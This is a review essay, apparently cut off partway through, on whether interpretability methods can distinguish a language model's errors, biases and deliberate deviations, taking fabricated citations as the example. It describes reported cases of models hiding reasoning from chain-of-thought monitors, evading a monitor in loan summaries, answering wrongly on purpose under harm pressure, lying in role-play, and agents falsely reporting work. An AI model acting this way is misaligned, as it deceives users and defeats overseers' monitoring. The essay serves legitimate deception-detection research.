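# Verifying the internal reasoning of neural networks: can interpretability tell error, bias and deliberate deviation apart?

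## Background: three reasons a network can give a wrong answer

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers want to use it, among other things, to find out why a network gave a wrong answer. A language model, a network that reads and writes text, can give a wrong answer for different reasons, and the answer often looks the same whatever the reason.

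Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for a source and the assistant cites a paper that does not exist. The journal is real, the listed authors work in the right field, and the title is plausible. Such citations are common. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers against bibliographic databases. They estimated that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025, based on the rise in unmatched references since chatbots came into use.

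A network asked for a source may cite a paper that does not exist for any of three reasons. It may have had no reference to give and pieced one together from familiar names and typical titles. This is an error, meaning a wrong output that the network produces because it lacks the right answer or fails to compute or retrieve it. Or training may have rewarded answers that carry references, so the network gives one when asked for a source, whether or not it has a real one. This is a bias, meaning that the output depends systematically on something that should not matter to the task (here, how the answer will look to a grader), with no aim to depart from the task. Or the network may represent that it has no such paper and supply one anyway to look convincing. This is deliberate deviation, meaning that the output departs from the request because the network represents both the request and a reason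 to do otherwise. A network "represents" something when a pattern in its internal numbers stands for that thing and later steps of the computation use the pattern. Philosophers dispute whether such patterns should be called beliefs and intentions. If a novelist asks for a fake bibliography, supplying one is not an error, a bias or a deliberate deviation, because it is what the novelist requested.

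People usually call all three kinds of wrong answer "hallucination", which blurs the differences between them. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, gives fake citations as an example of fabrication, but lists fabrication twice, once as mere behaviour and once as strategy. *HACK* (2025) repeats an older distinction between an untruthful answer, which is factually wrong, and a dishonest one, which conflicts with the model's internal "beliefs". *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) instead counts a false answer as a lie if the prompt gave the model an incentive to lie and the model has the true answer. This test works in a laboratory, where the experimenter wrote the prompt, but it is not much use to someone who has just found a strange reference in a report.

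Deliberate deviation is only a hypothetical explanation for invented citations, because audits count references that do not exist, and a count cannot show why a model produced them. There is decent evidence for the other two causes, error and bias. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% of the citations they generated were invalid. It attributed this to the limits of the models' bibliographic knowledge, which amounts to error. However, the same tests found no consistent benefit from online search, which should have helped if missing knowledge were the only cause, unless the models used it badly. As for bias, Zhao and colleagues studied invented references that name real scholars. Those scholars had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references, and they were somewhat more likely to have male names. So even a failure of memory can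 be biased, and one citation can have more than one cause.

The cause of a wrong answer determines both the remedy and how far to doubt the network's other work. If the network lacked the reference, a search tool or an instruction to leave gaps should help, and a user can still trust its work on subjects that its training text covered well. Better recall would not remove a bias towards answers that look well sourced. The developer has to change what training rewards, and the user has reason to doubt whatever else the same bias affects. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this wider effect in papers with invented references, where the valid references also leaned towards prolific, much-cited authors. Neither fix does much against deliberate deviation, because the network already had what it needed to answer properly. This case also gives the user the most to doubt, including the network's code,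 its results on safety tests and its account of itself, since a reason to mislead may extend beyond bibliographies.

### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a list of typically some thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer of the network reads from and adds to. A typical layer does two things. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens: the network computes a weight for each of them and adds a mixture of their contents in proportion to the weights. A feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector on its own. With x for the vector at one token, and leaving out some rescaling, a layer amounts to

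x ← x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x ← x + feedforward(x)

After the last layer (there are often dozens), the network converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. Activations are the numbers computed along the way, and they differ with every input. The weights, a much larger set of numbers that determines how the network transforms one vector into the next, stay the same.

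An assistant uses this loop to generate a citation one token at a time, first a surname, then perhaps a comma and a year. Unless it has a search tool, it never looks the reference up in a catalogue, and it produces real and invented references through the same computation.

Training sets the weights, usually in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm nudges them so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a vast body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that this stage produces falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their argument turns the model into a classifier. Take a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors, and call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

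err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_iiv is how often the classifier gets it wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), |V|/|E| is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. For most questions there are far more wrong answers than right ones, so the subtracted terms are small and the model errs about twice as often as the classifier, or more. The classifier does worst on arbitrary facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

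Titles of obscure papers seem to be facts of the same kind. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title and a year, and all three titles were wrong.

Post-training then shapes the pretrained network into an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model tuned to such tests learns to guess. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same pressure in training on human feedback, which can penalise "I don't know" and reward confident, well-formed answers. On this account, the typical invented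 citation is both an error, because the model lacks the fact, and a bias, because it habitually fills such gaps.

### Why the output and the written reasoning leave the cause open

Details of the output can look like clues to intent. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports earlier findings that fabricated citations always named real journals, and that 18% of them had hyperlinks, compared with 5% of real ones. A network that has only learned what references look like would also produce real journal names, and might well add links, so these details need not reflect an effort to convince.

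Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Every token the model writes becomes input for the next step, so the model can use this text as working memory. If the chain of thought behind the invented citation included "I can't recall a source, so I'll make one up", that would be strong evidence of deliberate deviation. An innocent sentence such as "I recall a paper on this from 2019" is much weaker evidence of an honest mistake, for a couple of reasons.

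A model's chain of thought is output, and training shapes it like any other output. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models that anyone can download, warns that their chains of thought can contain hallucinated content. It also cites an earlier finding that when developers penalised "bad thoughts" in the chain of thought, models could learn to hide those thoughts and keep misbehaving. OpenAI therefore put no direct training pressure on the two models' chains of thought.

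Models also do much of their computation without writing it out. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic that the company's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey worries that "black-box" methods, which rely on outputs and written reasoning, will catch less and less as models improve. "White-box" methods inspect the activations instead.

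### What it would take to verify internal reasoning

Many different algorithms can produce the same answers, so a network's behaviour alone does not reveal which one it runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a common motive for mechanistic interpretability, the search for the parts and causal steps inside a network that produce its behaviour. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the most ambitious hope as reading a network the way one reads a computer program. Diagnosing a single citation requires less than that, but more than a plausible explanation.

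Plausible explanations of a network's reasoning are easy to produce. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe activations in words. The descriptions read as plausible accounts of what the network was computing, but the training did not explicitly reward faithfulness, so the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods. An explanation can be verified only if it makes a prediction that could fail, usually about how the output changes when someone alters the internal state.

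For the invented citation, researchers would first need to find a pattern in the activations that separates papers the network has information about from papers it does not. They would read that pattern as the network begins the title, then alter it and check whether the network writes "I don't know of one" instead. If the pattern indicated an unknown paper while the network wrote the title, simple error would look unlikely, but this would not establish deliberate deviation. Kalai and colleagues mention earlier work showing that activations carry signals of whether an answer is correct and how uncertain the model is. Such a signal may well accompany ordinary guesses, and a trained tendency to supply references could override it without the network representing any purpose. To show deliberate deviation, researchers would also need evidence that the network represented a reason for inventing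 the citation and that this reason caused the output.

In a small experiment reported in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each. It got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of chance. A tester who saw only this second run would have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. The researchers traced the drop to attention. Harm-related features (patterns in the activations that stand for recognisable concepts) were interacting with a refusal feature and reducing the network's attention to the correct option. When the researchers turned down that one refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

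That rules out ignorance for most of the questions, but it does not show that the model planned to mislead, because a learned refusal reflex that shifts attention away from the right option would produce the same numbers.

### How to score a detector

Much of the evidence on lie detection consists of performance figures for detectors, programs that score each answer by how suspicious it looks. Suppose a detector scores nine citations. Four are deliberate inventions, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five are honest, with scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. An investigator who flags everything above 0.5 catches three of the four inventions, a true positive rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the five honest citations, a false positive rate of 20%.

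Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, which here is (75% + 80%) / 2 = 77.5%. Plain accuracy is misleading when lies are rare. If one answer in a hundred is a lie, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

Both rates change with the threshold. At 0.25, the investigator catches all four invented citations but flags two honest ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the lie scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

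A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless when lies are rare. If ten of 10,000 answers were lies, a detector with the rates above would catch seven or eight of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms. Maxim Topaz's team at Columbia University screened more than 97 million biomedical references for fabrications. Topaz told the Chinese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the hardest technical problem, because even a tiny error rate produces many of them at that scale. A false positive rate of one in a thousand would have produced about 97,000 false alarms.

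All these figures also depend on which examples the experimenter includes in the honest set. If that set contains only true statements, a detector can reach an AUROC near 1.0 by detecting falsehood, or mere uncertainty, and its score then doesn't show whether it can tell a lie from a mistake. For the invented citation, the honest set has to include false citations that the network produced in error.

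## Conceptual arguments: when does a wrong answer count as deliberate?

Before researchers can test a lie detector on invented citations, somebody has to decide which ones the network invented deliberately and which it produced by mistake. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet do this with enough confidence. All three work at Google DeepMind, and they think a reliable detector would be well worth having. They doubt that anyone could currently tell whether a detector was reliable. Their argument has three premises:

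1. Researchers can validate a detector only on cases that they have already labelled, with confidence, as deceptive or honest.
2. Labelling a case as deceptive means making a claim about what the model believes and what it is trying to bring about.
3. For current language models, the evidence often leaves those beliefs and goals open.

If all three hold, researchers lack the cases they would need to show that a detector works. A working detector might still exist. But a detector matters most when it flags a model whose behaviour looks fine, and a developer would need good grounds to halt a release because of that flag alone.

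Premise 2 depends on what "deceptive" means. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. According to Williams and colleagues, the standard definitions in philosophy are similar. Deceiving people means intentionally causing them to form a false belief, and lying means telling them something false that one does not believe. A joke, a novel or a mistake can therefore contain falsehoods without being a lie. Williams and colleagues point out that there would be little reason to look for deception inside the network if a model counted as deceptive whenever its answers predictably misled people, whatever it intended or believed.

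Deliberate deviation is a wider category than strategic deception, because a model can depart from a request for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs. For example, it might write poor code for a project it represents as harmful, and tell the user it is doing so. Calling this deliberate still requires a claim about what the model represents and why it acts, so premise 2 applies too. Premise 3 is the one that needs evidence, and Smith and colleagues support it with three problems they found in existing tests.

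### Reflex or strategy

Some deceptive behaviour involves no strategy. Smith and colleagues sort deception into levels, adapting a scheme that Mitchell and Thompson introduced for animals in 1986. At the lowest level, deception is passive, as when a stick insect looks like a twig because it cannot look like anything else. Conditioned deception is a response to a cue, as when an opossum plays dead because it feels threatened. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then runs out to play, has given its owner a false belief, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Complex or tactical deception happens because of its effect on another mind. A poker player bluffs because they expect the opponent to fold, and would play the same hand differently against someone who never folds.

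The dog and the poker player differ in what they would do if circumstances changed. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a conditioned response. The same reasoning applies to a model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The answers mislead Alice, but the model is probably just carrying out a trained response, whatever Alice thinks. Other cases are harder to classify. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications so that nationality influenced the decision without a monitor noticing. This could reflect either a plan or a habit of describing some nationalities more critically.

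Researchers have overlooked mundane explanations before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Several teams believed that their animals were composing sentences. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that a chimpanzee called Nim would do the same, but he documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's most famous "sentence", 16 signs long, was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace asked whether the apes had simply learned that signing frantically brought treats sooner, an explanation that most earlier analyses had not ruled out. Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including a reliance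 on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

The mundane explanation for an invented citation is that training gave the model a habit of supplying references, which would be both a conditioned response and a bias. To show that the invention was deliberate, researchers would have to find that it depends on something that would not affect a mere habit, such as whether the user could tell that the citation was fake.

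### Role play

Developers train assistants to be honest, so examples of them lying are hard to collect. Researchers often get around this by writing a scenario in which a lie makes sense. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark that measures how readily models lie, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents underneath the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the facility's regular power cuts could explain any gaps in the security records. The President arrives, mentions a possible breach and demands a yes or no answer on whether the documents are still secure.

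Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the President an assurance that contradicted a fact in the prompt, and described itself snapping to attention and keeping a calm face, as a thriller would. MASK would label this answer dishonest because of the contradiction, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. It may have been playing a role, like an actor who says false things on stage and expects the audience to know that they are false.

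To test this doubt, they showed several Google models system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) from MASK and from real developers, and asked whether a model would be likely to encounter them in real use. All the models except Gemma 3 27B, a smaller one, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. Asked to guess the job of each prompt's writer, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones. In another test, they followed a MASK scenario with "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked Gemini to describe itself, and it almost always stopped playing the role.

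The results are suggestive, though Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking whether a scene is plausible may itself prompt the model to judge it implausible. A model might treat the President as real while answering him and call the scene fake only when asked. The comparison with an actor may also hold only in part, because a network that can continue almost any text may not have a "real" character behind the role in the way that an actor has a life offstage.

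MASK can also label a misleading answer as honest. In another of its scenarios, the staff of a church know that the building has rodents, and a visitor asks whether they are aware of any. The model said yes, but it made up a pest-control service and claimed that the animals were nowhere near the sanctuary. MASK marked the answer as honest because its procedure checks only the statement that the staff are aware of the rodents. Such errors do less harm when comparing models' overall honesty, the benchmark's purpose, than when testing a detector that has to judge single answers.

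A third example resembles the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment described earlier, in which accuracy fell to about chance once the user stated a harmful purpose. In an early version of the Harm Pressure dataset, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help create a bioweapon and a wrong one would prevent harm, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added an explanation. In one case, it said its answer was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal".

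A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to disclose it. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma's wrong letter was a compromise between refusing and obeying the one-letter rule. They also allow that Gemma may have tried to deceive the user and failed to suppress the disclaimer. If the added text is accurate, the wrong letter is a deliberate deviation without strategic deception, because Gemma had a reason to depart from the request and disclosed it. If Gemma instead interpreted the prompt as a hint to answer wrongly, the wrong letter was not a deviation.

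### When the prompt changes the belief

Many tests measure what a model believes in a neutral conversation, then put it in a different situation and count any contradiction as a lie. This assumes that the belief stays the same. Smith and colleagues checked this assumption by giving Gemini a system prompt that suggested it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, such as "You are a helpful assistant" followed by the developer's name. Gemini then said that it was Qwen. The usual procedure would count this as a lie, because without the prompt Gemini says that it is Gemini.

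But the sentence that ended the secret-agent performance rarely worked here. Gemini kept describing itself as Qwen, and changing its answer took extensive interrogation with convincing evidence, or something close to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to break through a model's training). Gemini dropped the role easily when the system prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" or assigned an obviously fictional character, which suggests that it was not just obeying the plain version of the prompt. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain version probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but sincere.

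Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give a reason for caution in *Believe It or Not*. They tried to implant 24 false claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and measured how deeply the model adopted each one. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. With a persuasive system prompt, the model used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in rough estimates several logical steps away from baking. But when the researchers told it to answer from first principles, or had a second model argue with it for four turns, it often abandoned the claim. Its activations also differed from those for facts it had learned in training. The researchers conclude that prompting had not really changed the model's belief.

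When the model was fine-tuned on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the false claim were true, mixed with ordinary web text, the claim usually survived both challenges and looked more like genuine knowledge inside the network. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The two findings are compatible, because a false identity may be much easier for a model to accept than a false oven temperature. A model has seen a great deal of text about baking, which a prompt has to overcome, but it has little besides its training and its system prompt to indicate which company made it. The evidence about Gemini is also purely behavioural, and giving way under interrogation is ambiguous, since both a liar and an honest person who was misinformed may give up a story when the evidence mounts.

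### Attempts to get around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They recommend further work on several of them but think that none solves the problem.

The most popular approach is to set intent aside and look for known falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. These are easier to produce in quantity, and a model that deceives people strategically will usually have to say something it disbelieves at some point, if only in answer to follow-up questions. But this approach still depends on establishing what the model believes. A model that gives wrong answers after a trigger may register them as false, or training may have taught it that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a line of fiction counts as a falsehood. A detector that only checks for disbelieved statements could also miss deception that involves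 no falsehood. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some of them reliably deceived by making statements that were misleading but not false.

Another workaround is to take labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But any deception the model doesn't write about gets labelled honest. A detector that scores well on these labels might have learned to spot written plans to deceive, and could miss a model that deceives without writing them. Smith and colleagues think the approach is sound for the models they studied, which needed written reasoning to carry out complicated plans, but they expect it to become less reliable as models do more without written reasoning.

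Researchers can also train a belief into a model and then have the model deny it. They still have to check that the model acquired the belief, using the same methods as for any other model. For example, in *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) looked for the hidden beliefs of 13 specially trained models in their chains of thought. The better a model conceals its belief, the harder it is to confirm by questioning. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender that a model never reveals but that influences its answers.

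Researchers could instead study deception "in the wild", especially in agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). If an agent reports running a test it never ran, its report contradicts its actions, which is better evidence of deception than two conflicting statements. But natural cases have more possible explanations than designed ones, and many may turn out to be reflexes that training happened to reward.

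Lastly, detectors developed on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but they object that nobody could check it without confirmed cases of strategic deception.

They also propose a test that needs no labels for individual lies, which would get around premise 1. Two equally able models play a game that rewards bluffing, and only one has a lie detector. If that model wins clearly more than half the games, the detector must be providing useful information. In a game such as Werewolf, where some players secretly belong to the opposing side, a detector could succeed just by recognising who has a reason to lie, so it would have to help in other games too. Even then, the result would show only that the detector picks up bluffs in games, which may have little in common with an invented reference.

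### What it takes for a model to believe something

Most of these difficulties depend on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts what it does. People often treat chatbots this way. For example, a programmer who says that the model "thinks" the project uses a different software tool, and corrects the prompt accordingly, has made a successful prediction.

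The method works best when some of the facts are already known. Beliefs, desires and actions are related, so knowing two of them helps to work out the third. Researchers can fairly safely guess that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. With a language model, researchers are often unsure of both the desires and the beliefs, and in a plain conversation the only actions they can observe are the model's replies.

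*AI Wellbeing* (2025), in discussing whether AI agents have beliefs, quotes a definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that shows where the uncertainty comes from. For Stalnaker, people believe something if they are inclined to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it were true. They desire something if they are inclined to act in ways that would bring it about if their beliefs were true. Each definition relies on the other. Suppose a model invents a reference. It may believe that the paper exists and want to help, or believe that there is no such paper and want to look well informed. Both combinations predict the same citation, so telling them apart requires more observations, such as whether the model still cites the paper when only a real one would serve its supposed goal.

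On the representational view, by contrast, a belief requires an internal structure that stands for what the system believes, perhaps something like a sentence in a language of thought. This view suits interpretability better because any belief would have a structure that researchers could look for. For Dennett, such a structure might be sufficient for a belief, but it is not necessary. So if a thorough search of a model's activations found no representation of "this paper does not exist", someone who holds the representational view could conclude that the model had no such belief, but someone who follows Dennett could not.

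Some critics deny that language models could have beliefs, because all they do is predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth might also help a model predict text. They consider it mostly an empirical question whether a given model does this.

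Their own experiments show how easily a search for belief can fail. They trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to separate true statements from false ones in LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model. On scientific facts from outside the training set, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it to only 53% to 60%. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones. Williams and colleagues note that later researchers built datasets to address this failure.

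A more general problem is that many properties coincide with truth on any list of statements that people can label with confidence. "True and commonly believed" is one of them. Logical consistency does not settle the matter either. One probing method uses no labels and instead requires that the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. But for any statement x and any property P,

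Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

so a probe that had found "true and commonly believed" could satisfy the requirement as well as one that had found truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this method, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the probes had mostly learned which sentences contained a negation.

Even an accurate probe may not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle neither believes them nor trades on them. Similarly, a probe can extract correct answers from information that the network never uses in that way.

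Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turned these lessons into four criteria, each of which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent verdicts when someone rephrases a statement, negates it or combines it with another.
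- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects, so that a method developed on cities also works on plants.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

The criterion of use is the hardest to check. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest altering the state and watching the output. If researchers push a model's representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper for the rain, it was probably using that representation. But true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest adviser, and the same change would affect their answers differently. Researchers therefore need some idea of what the model is trying to do before they can predict the right effect. Looking inside the network adds a lot of evidence but still leaves uncertainty about the model's goals.

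### Descriptions of intent and descriptions of algorithms

Even perfect knowledge of a network's computations might not reveal whether it is deceiving someone. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) distinguishes descriptions of intent, such as "the model wants the user to think the paper exists", from descriptions of algorithms, such as "this direction in the activations lowers the probability of that token". Interpretability methods produce descriptions of algorithms, so building a deception detector requires a way to infer intent from them.

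The step from internal variables to intentional states would be easy if each state matched one variable, which Angelou and Smith call a simple correspondence. Their example is refusal, since researchers have found a direction in the activations of some models that reliably triggers it. But a state such as deceiving someone might be made up of many simpler ones, or a network might implement it in several overlapping ways. It might also belong to the network as a whole rather than to any part of it. Angelou and Smith illustrate this with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, as if it were another building.

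Smith, Chughtai and Nanda give two examples of systems without a simple correspondence between behaviour and internal workings. One is a giant lookup table that stores a language model's answer to every question. Some of the answers might be deceptive by any behavioural standard, but nothing in the table would distinguish them, so an investigator could identify them only by knowing the right answers. The other is a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside and opens a line of attack for another. Each one results from the search, so the program may contain nothing that represents "discovered attack", yet an opponent can learn to expect them. Smith and colleagues do not think language models work quite like either system, but the examples show that a pattern of behaviour can be real and predictable without having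 an internal marker.

One good reply in the published comments on Angelou and Smith's essay is that some intentional states, such as refusal, do seem to have simple correlates, and there is evidence that the same holds for beliefs such as "Paris is the capital of France". If so, researchers could look for cases in which a model believes one thing and says another, which would cover lying in general, without needing a complete theory of how intent relates to algorithms.

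The authors agreed that this might work for some states, but they doubted that it would extend from fixed facts to judgements such as "this safeguard is adequate". They pointed out that it would miss a model that says whatever the listener wants to hear, whether or not it is true. One of them conceded that the essay may have been overconfident, and that a probe trained on labelled examples might not need the theory. But such a probe still needs labels, so it has the problem that Smith and colleagues describe.

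When a network invents a citation, whether it has information about the paper is close to a fixed fact, and a readable internal signal for it is plausible. The network's reason for inventing the citation is more like a judgement about a situation, and may have no such signal. Researchers should therefore find it easier to rule out ignorance than to tell whether the invention was planned or habitual.

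### What each cause predicts

These arguments suggest four tests for whether a wrong answer is deliberate. Researchers can ask the question again without the original pressure, persona or incentive. They can look inside the network for a trace of the right answer while it writes the wrong one. They can change who is watching, for instance by telling the model that a librarian will check every reference. And they can change what the user believes, for instance by having the user mention that they already know the literature.

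The table below combines the arguments above and does not appear in this form in any of the works discussed. The cases in its last two rows are the easiest to mistake for deliberate deviation. A conditioned response can be a form of bias, but it has its own row because it can look strategic.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Neutral re-ask | Internal trace of the right answer | Change in who is watching | Change in what the listener believes |
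|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Still wrong, or varies from try to try | Usually absent; may be present if retrieval failed | Little effect | Little effect |
| Bias | Improves only if the new question removes the biasing factor | Present or absent | Little effect, unless the observer is the biasing factor | Little effect, unless the bias is towards agreeing with the listener |
| Deliberate deviation | Right, if the reason to deviate has gone | Present, alongside a reason that drives the output | Changes if the reason involves being caught | Changes if the aim is to mislead; otherwise may not |
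| Conditioned response | Right, if the cue is missing | Present or absent | Changes only if the new wording adds or removes a cue | Usually persists, like the whining dog |
| Sincere change of belief caused by the prompt | Right, because the prompt has gone | Weak or absent while the prompt is in place | Little effect | Little effect, unless the listener offers evidence |

A conditioned response can look like deliberate deviation in every column if training has taught the network enough cues. A model might stop inventing references at the word "librarian" because similar words went with penalties in training, without representing that anyone would check. Researchers can make this explanation less likely by conveying the same fact in a form that is unlikely to have appeared in training, such as a calendar entry that shows the librarian at work that afternoon. They can also alter the network's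 representation of what the listener believes, if they can find it, and see whether the answer changes to match. Flattery needs a separate check, because a model that flatters users also responds to their beliefs. A flattering model moves its answer towards what the user already thinks, while a deceptive one would choose any falsehood the user might still believe.

A sincere change of belief is hardest to tell from a lie when the question is simply asked again in a neutral way. Gemini identifies itself as Qwen under one prompt and as Gemini without it, but a lying model would do the same. Changing the observer or the listener may not help, since some liars give the same answer to everyone. The remaining evidence is the model's internal state. If a state that met Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria still represented "Gemini" while the model wrote "Qwen", the answer would be at least a known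 falsehood, although the model might still be playing a role. If the state had switched to "Qwen", the answer would be a sincere mistake.

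## Methods that read activations, and how their explanations are tested

Researchers must read a model's activations to find out whether it still represents "Gemini" when it writes "Qwen". They have four main families of methods. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders read activations without changing them. In causal interventions, researchers change activations and measure the effect on the output. Attribution graphs trace one answer back through a simplified copy of the network. The fourth family is newer and describes activations in words, as in the work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

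To explain why a model invented a citation, researchers using any method have to answer three questions. Do the activations contain the relevant information, such as whether the model has learned about the paper? Does the network use that information when it writes the citation? And does the evidence rule out other explanations that would fit equally well? Researchers often have good evidence on the first question and much less on the other two.

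### Linear probes

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations indicate that a paper is unknown to it. They write a few thousand requests for sources, half about papers the model can reliably name and half about papers that do not exist. For each request, they record the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the title. They label each recording "known" or "unknown" and train a probe to predict the label from the recording.

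A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It passes the total through the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the paper is unknown. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −1, and b = −0.5, the total is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so p is about 0.73. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for unknown papers and close to 0 for known ones. The researchers then test the probe on new requests.

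A high probe score shows that the activations contain something that correlates with the label, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. The network may never compute that sum or anything like it. A low score is only weak evidence that the information is missing, since the network could store it in a more complicated form. A probe can also learn something that merely correlates with its labels. If the requests about nonexistent papers contain rarer words, the probe may learn to detect rare words. Levinstein and Herrmann's truth probes similarly learned something that failed on negated sentences.

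### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what researchers thought to label, but sparse autoencoders need no labels. They are based on the idea, called superposition, that a network can represent more concepts than there are numbers in its vectors by using overlapping directions, one for each concept. This can work because only a few concepts matter at any one token.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate the overlapping directions. It rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a long list of learned features:

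z = TopK(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

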